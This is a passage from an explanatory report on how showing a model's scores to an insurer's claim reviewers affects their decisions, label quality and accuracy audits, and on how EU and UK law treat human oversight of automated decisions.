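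In the Colorado trial, however, teams benefited from the scores without following them at all. None of the laboratory experiments found a comparable effect from a number alone. The nearest parallel is the DeepMind study, in which search results and quotations helped raters more than verdicts did. For the Colorado teams, the score served partly as a summary of hundreds of facts they had no time to read. An insurance claim with a form, a policy and a doctor's letter leaves less for a score to summarise, so the insurer shouldn't count on the same benefit.

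Limited staff also affected how these agencies could use a score. Allegheny investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after it introduced its tool, and the Colorado teams investigated about 30% with or without the score. A worker who took on one more family generally had to leave out another, so the score helped workers decide which families to prioritize. The insurer's reviewers, by contrast, have no quota of claims to pay. If seeing a column of scores above 0.5 led them to pay more claims, nothing in the workflow would bring the total back down.

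The field studies differ on whether the effect lasts. In the western county, it faded even as more teams consulted the tool. In the Colorado trial, harm fell by a similar amount for children who entered during the first three quarters of the sample. There was no reduction for those in the last quarter, but hospital records covered those children for only a short time. An insurer that tests its screen for a month could easily mistake a novelty effect for a permanent one.

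## Training labels, audits and legal duties

An insurer usually keeps its reviewers' decisions, and engineers treat each one as the right answer, or *label*, for that claim. They train the next version of the model on these labels and test the current version by counting how often it matches them. Both uses become unreliable if the model influenced the reviewers' decisions.

### How visible scores inflate measured accuracy

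Suppose the model's recommendation is wrong on 40 of 100 escalated claims. Reviewers who don't see the model's score correct 24 of those errors, while reviewers who see it correct 16. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation.

| Out of 100 claims | Score hidden | Score visible |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is correct | 60 | 60 |
| Reviewer's answer matches the model's | 76 | 84 |
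| Reviewer's answer is correct | 84 | 76 |

The insurer can observe only the middle row. Measured against these labels, the model is 76% accurate when reviewers don't see its score and 84% accurate when they do. Its true accuracy is 60% in both cases, and the apparent gain comes from eight errors that reviewers let through.

An eight-point difference can decide whether a model passes a test. Yorke notes that in an example from a UK government testing framework, a model passes if reviewers judge more than 80% of its sampled outputs acceptable. By that standard, this model would fail if the reviewers had not seen its scores and pass if they had.

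Real reviewers also overturn correct recommendations, which lowers the model's measured accuracy. Suppose the model's recommendations are right 57.5% of the time, and a reviewer is right on 70% of claims, with errors unrelated to the model's. If she doesn't see the score, she agrees with the model on 53% of claims, so her labels slightly understate its accuracy. If she sees the score and switches to the model's answer in 40% of disagreements, she agrees with it on 72% of claims, and her labels overstate its accuracy.

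The blind figure is easier to repair. If the insurer knows that she is right 70% of the time and that her errors are unrelated to the model's, it can work back to the model's true accuracy:

$$a=\frac{m-(1-h)}{2h-1}=\frac{0.53-0.30}{0.40}=0.575$$

Here $m$ is the share of claims on which she and the model agree, and $h$ is her own accuracy. With the visible-score figure of 72%, the same formula gives an accuracy of about 105%, which is impossible.

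Visible scores also distort calibration checks. Suppose again that 100 claims show a score of 0.60 but only 50 are valid. The same reviewer, working blind, would label 50 valid. If she saw the scores and switched to the model's recommendation to pay in 40% of disagreements, she would label 70 valid, and the insurer would conclude that 0.60 was too low.

Retraining can make the errors permanent, because each error a reviewer accepts becomes a confirmed training example. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes this loop in systems where one AI model grades another's output. People correct the grades they disagree with, and engineers feed the corrections back to the grading model as examples. If seeing the grades has anchored those people, their corrections reinforce the model's bias. The insurer faces the same risk because nobody reviews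 the 8,500 automatic decisions, so the queue is its main source of human labels.

### Annotators who saw suggested labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this inflation with 410 online workers. In the main test, workers read 200 excerpts from New York community discussions about COVID-19 and chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

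The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each group's answers using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Although neither model's output had changed, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against people who had read its suggestions, and Llama, a model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same kind of comparison.

Taking the majority label from five workers offered little protection against GPT-4's influence, since all five had seen the same suggestions. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers also chose rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted those themes in advance. Organisations often treat close agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, so the contaminated set would have looked more reliable. Anyone using the labels to study vaccination would also have drawn different conclusions, since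 the theme of basing decisions on data appeared in 4 excerpts in the unaided set and 19 in an assisted one.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided workers, but they also had to rate the suggestions. They felt more confident in their answers than unaided workers did.

Some of the rise in F1 may be a real improvement in the labels, because the task had no independent right answer and people can notice something they missed when they see a suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying text in several languages, a language model flagged "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the annotators had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also deliberately chose an ambiguous task and used untrained workers. Whether a claim is valid under a policy is usually less open to interpretation,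 so the insurer should expect less inflation than in that study.

The *WhoSaidIt* annotators made their first judgments before seeing the model's output, as in judge-first review. An expert later re-examined cases chosen mainly because the annotators' judgments differed from the model's output. Choosing cases this way makes good use of an expert's time, but it can leave uncorrected any errors that the annotators and the model both made.

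Dropping the disputed cases from the test set doesn't help either. Yorke tried this with the questions to British prime ministers, keeping only the 908 of 1,199 on which all eight configurations of GPT-4o agreed. The default configuration's measured accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, though no labels changed. On 191 of the 908, the label the configurations agreed on differed from the human coders' label.

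### A blind sample inside a live queue

The insurer can measure the effect of showing scores by hiding them on a random share of escalated claims. The software picks these claims as they enter the queue and stores every score, including the hidden ones. Each reviewer receives claims of both kinds, so better reviewers can't explain a difference between the two groups. But a reviewer who sees scores on most of her claims may work differently on the others, for example by trusting her own reading less, and this comparison would miss that.

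A specialist then determines whether each claim in both groups was valid, without knowing the score, the reviewer's answer or the group. The insurer can't treat the reviewers' answers as correct, because it is testing those answers.

The insurer compares accuracy, time per claim and deference to the model. Agreement alone is a poor measure of deference, because a good reviewer and a good model will often agree independently. The blind claims supply the missing baseline. If reviewers match the recommendation on 53% of blind claims and 72% of the others, the estimated share of disagreements in which they switch is

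$$c=\frac{0.72-0.53}{1-0.53}\approx 0.40$$

The estimate assumes that seeing the score never pushes a reviewer away from the model's answer. The insurer can monitor both this figure and the time per claim before the specialist has finished, because neither requires knowing which claims were valid. It needs the specialist's answers to work out whether the switching does harm.

Accuracy needs far more cases. For two equal groups with accuracy near $p$, the number of cases needed in each to detect a difference $d$ is roughly

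$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $d$. If accuracy is around 70%, the insurer needs about 3,700 cases per group to detect a difference of 3 percentage points, and about 330 per group to detect a difference of 10 points.

At 1,500 escalated claims a month, the larger test takes about five months and the smaller one about two weeks. A one-month test with claims split evenly would reliably detect only differences of 6.6 points or more. Most of the effects calculated earlier for the insurer's queue are smaller than that, so a non-significant result after a month would be weak evidence that the screen had no effect. If the insurer hid the score on only 10% of claims, detecting a 3-point difference would take more than a year, even with a specialist checking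 every claim.

Double review reduces the specialist's work. Two reviewers decide the same claim, one with the score and one without, and the specialist settles only the claims on which they disagree. If each reviewer is right about 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 42% of claims. The specialist would then check about 1,540 claims instead of more than 7,300, but about 3,700 claims would need a second reviewer.

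The claims reviewed without a score also give the insurer labels that the score hasn't influenced, which it can reserve for testing or use in training. These labels will still contain human mistakes. According to the University of New Hampshire essay, grading without support is slow, and people change their criteria as they grade. Yes-or-no claims are simpler than the long AI answers the essay discusses, but two specialists could still disagree about a doctor's letter dated two days late.

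### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes some medical devices and tools for assessing creditworthiness. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the system's developer, must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely on the output too much.

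These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities are treated separately.

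The travel insurer may fall outside Article 14. Legal 500's summary of Annex III mentions risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, which doesn't appear to cover deciding travel claims. A lender or hospital with a similar queue is more likely to be covered.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act is wrong to place the duty about automation bias on the provider, or at least on the provider alone. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but over-reliance also depends on things controlled by the organisation using the system, such as how it organises the work. That organisation's duty under Article 26(2) is to assign competent people. They also point out that proving over-reliance requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which nobody can establish for many decisions.

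Article 14 does not state whether a reviewer must see the output on every case, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Permanent blind review would be hard to defend if the reviewers were the only people assigned to oversee the model, since they could not interpret or override an output they never saw. It would be easier to defend if someone else compared the stored scores with the blind decisions and had the power to stop the system. Blind review also leaves no model decision in place, because the model has not decided the escalated cases.

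If an organisation shows the score, the clause on correct interpretation is a reason to tell reviewers how accurate the score is on escalated cases, not just on the whole caseload. The clause on automation bias might require only training or a warning. But making reviewers aware of the bias is a weak safeguard, and the disclaimer in the COMPAS experiment made no detectable difference to accuracy. Comparing claims reviewed without the score to those reviewed with it would give much better evidence of whether reviewers rely on the score too much.

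### Scores that decisions draw on strongly

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include consent and decisions necessary for a contract. The insurer's greatest legal risk under Article 22 probably comes from the 2,500 claims it refuses automatically, and changing what reviewers see on screen does not affect that risk.

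The score can still matter on claims that a person decides. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. A bank made the lending decision, but a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the score would count only as preparation for the bank's decision, and people would lose the protection of Article 22. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

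A reviewer can't draw strongly on a score she doesn't see, so hiding the score is good evidence that she made the decision on an escalated claim herself. This evidence is weaker if the order of the queue or a colour code reveals the score.

Showing the score isn't unlawful on this reading, but the insurer would need to know how much its reviewers depend on it. SCHUFA involved an outside agency and a separate lender, so applying its reasoning to a score made and used within one company is a further inference. Reviewers who match the model on 72% of claims also fall well short of following it in almost all cases. If they matched it on 97%, the blind sample would help show whether they were copying the model or reaching the same answers independently.

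The Dutch data protection authority enforced Article 22 in August 2026, when it fined Uber €825 million over automatic suspensions and deactivations of drivers, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber has appealed. The authority found that no human assessment had taken place, so the case offers little direct guidance on reviewers who defer too much. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, a legal comment on the fine, a "routine approval" of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be enough either.

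### Meaningful involvement in UK law

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

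The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, set out its interpretation in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making. A person involved in a decision should:

- review it at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
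- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants organisations to apply these criteria to every decision about a person and to record how the human was involved. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain fully automated. The blind sample therefore tests the quality of a review process but can't replace it.

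This guidance is still provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq reported that the ICO planned to publish a final version in the summer. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was due in November.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a recruitment example that is useful to an organisation that shows the score. A hiring manager who weighs a candidate's score together with the profile and answers is meaningfully involved, but a manager who clicks to reject another candidate in the same hiring round because of a low automated score may not be. By analogy, a reviewer who considers the 0.62 score after reading the traveller's whole file should count as meaningfully involved, while one who glances at a score of 0.38 and refuses might not.

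Hiding the score also seems compatible with the draft, though this too is an inference. A blind reviewer has the claim form, the policy and the letter, and she makes the decision herself. The criterion about understanding the system's outputs is harder to satisfy if she never sees any. Training on past scores or an explanation of why the model escalates claims might satisfy it, but the ICO's criteria don't settle whether she must see the score for the claim she is reviewing.

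Older ICO advice gave reasons both for showing scores and for hiding them. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* reports a suggestion that reviewers could use a confidence score on each output to see when a case needs more attention. In the insurer's queue, an escalation notice already flags those cases. On the other side, Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) says organisations should watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output.

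### Contesting an output and ratifying it

One accountability argument for showing the score is that it lets reviewers notice and report scoring errors. If the model gives low scores to genuine letters from foreign clinics, a reviewer who sees 0.36 beside such a letter can report the problem. A blind reviewer would decide the claim correctly but never learn that the model had given it a low score. Meanwhile, similar claims scoring 0.34 would be refused automatically. The Allegheny call workers who recognised wrong scores could do so only because the scores were on their screens.

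The insurer can find such a pattern without showing scores during review. If reviewers who can't see the scores accept 90% of the foreign letters that score between 0.35 and 0.40, comparing stored scores with decisions will reveal it, probably more reliably than scattered complaints from staff. But when scores are hidden, someone has to run this comparison and have the authority to change the model, or its mistakes will go unnoticed or uncorrected.

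The opposing argument is about how people respond to outputs they always see. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that policymakers may confuse human presence with human judgment. Spatola reports that systems that gave direct answers were associated with more reliance over time than systems that supported people's deliberation. When a direct-answer system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. A reviewer in that position would be responsible for refusing the traveller's claim but would contribute little to the decision.

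Spatola recommends testing whether staff can still detect a model's failures after long exposure to it. The insurer could do part of this testing with a permanent blind sample. If reviewers were right on 70% of blind claims in their first month and 64% a year later, on claims of similar difficulty, they might be losing the ability to judge a file for themselves. Over the same period, they could agree with the model more often on the other claims, and managers could mistake that for progress.

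The record also matters to the traveller, who may ask why the insurer refused her claim. If the reviewer worked blind, the written reasons can't have been composed to fit the model's score. If the reviewer saw the 0.62, then to explain the refusal honestly the insurer needs a log of what the screen displayed and when. Judge-first review adds the reviewer's first answer to that log, but storing the model's score may also make the reviewer more likely to agree with it, as the chest X-ray experiment suggested.
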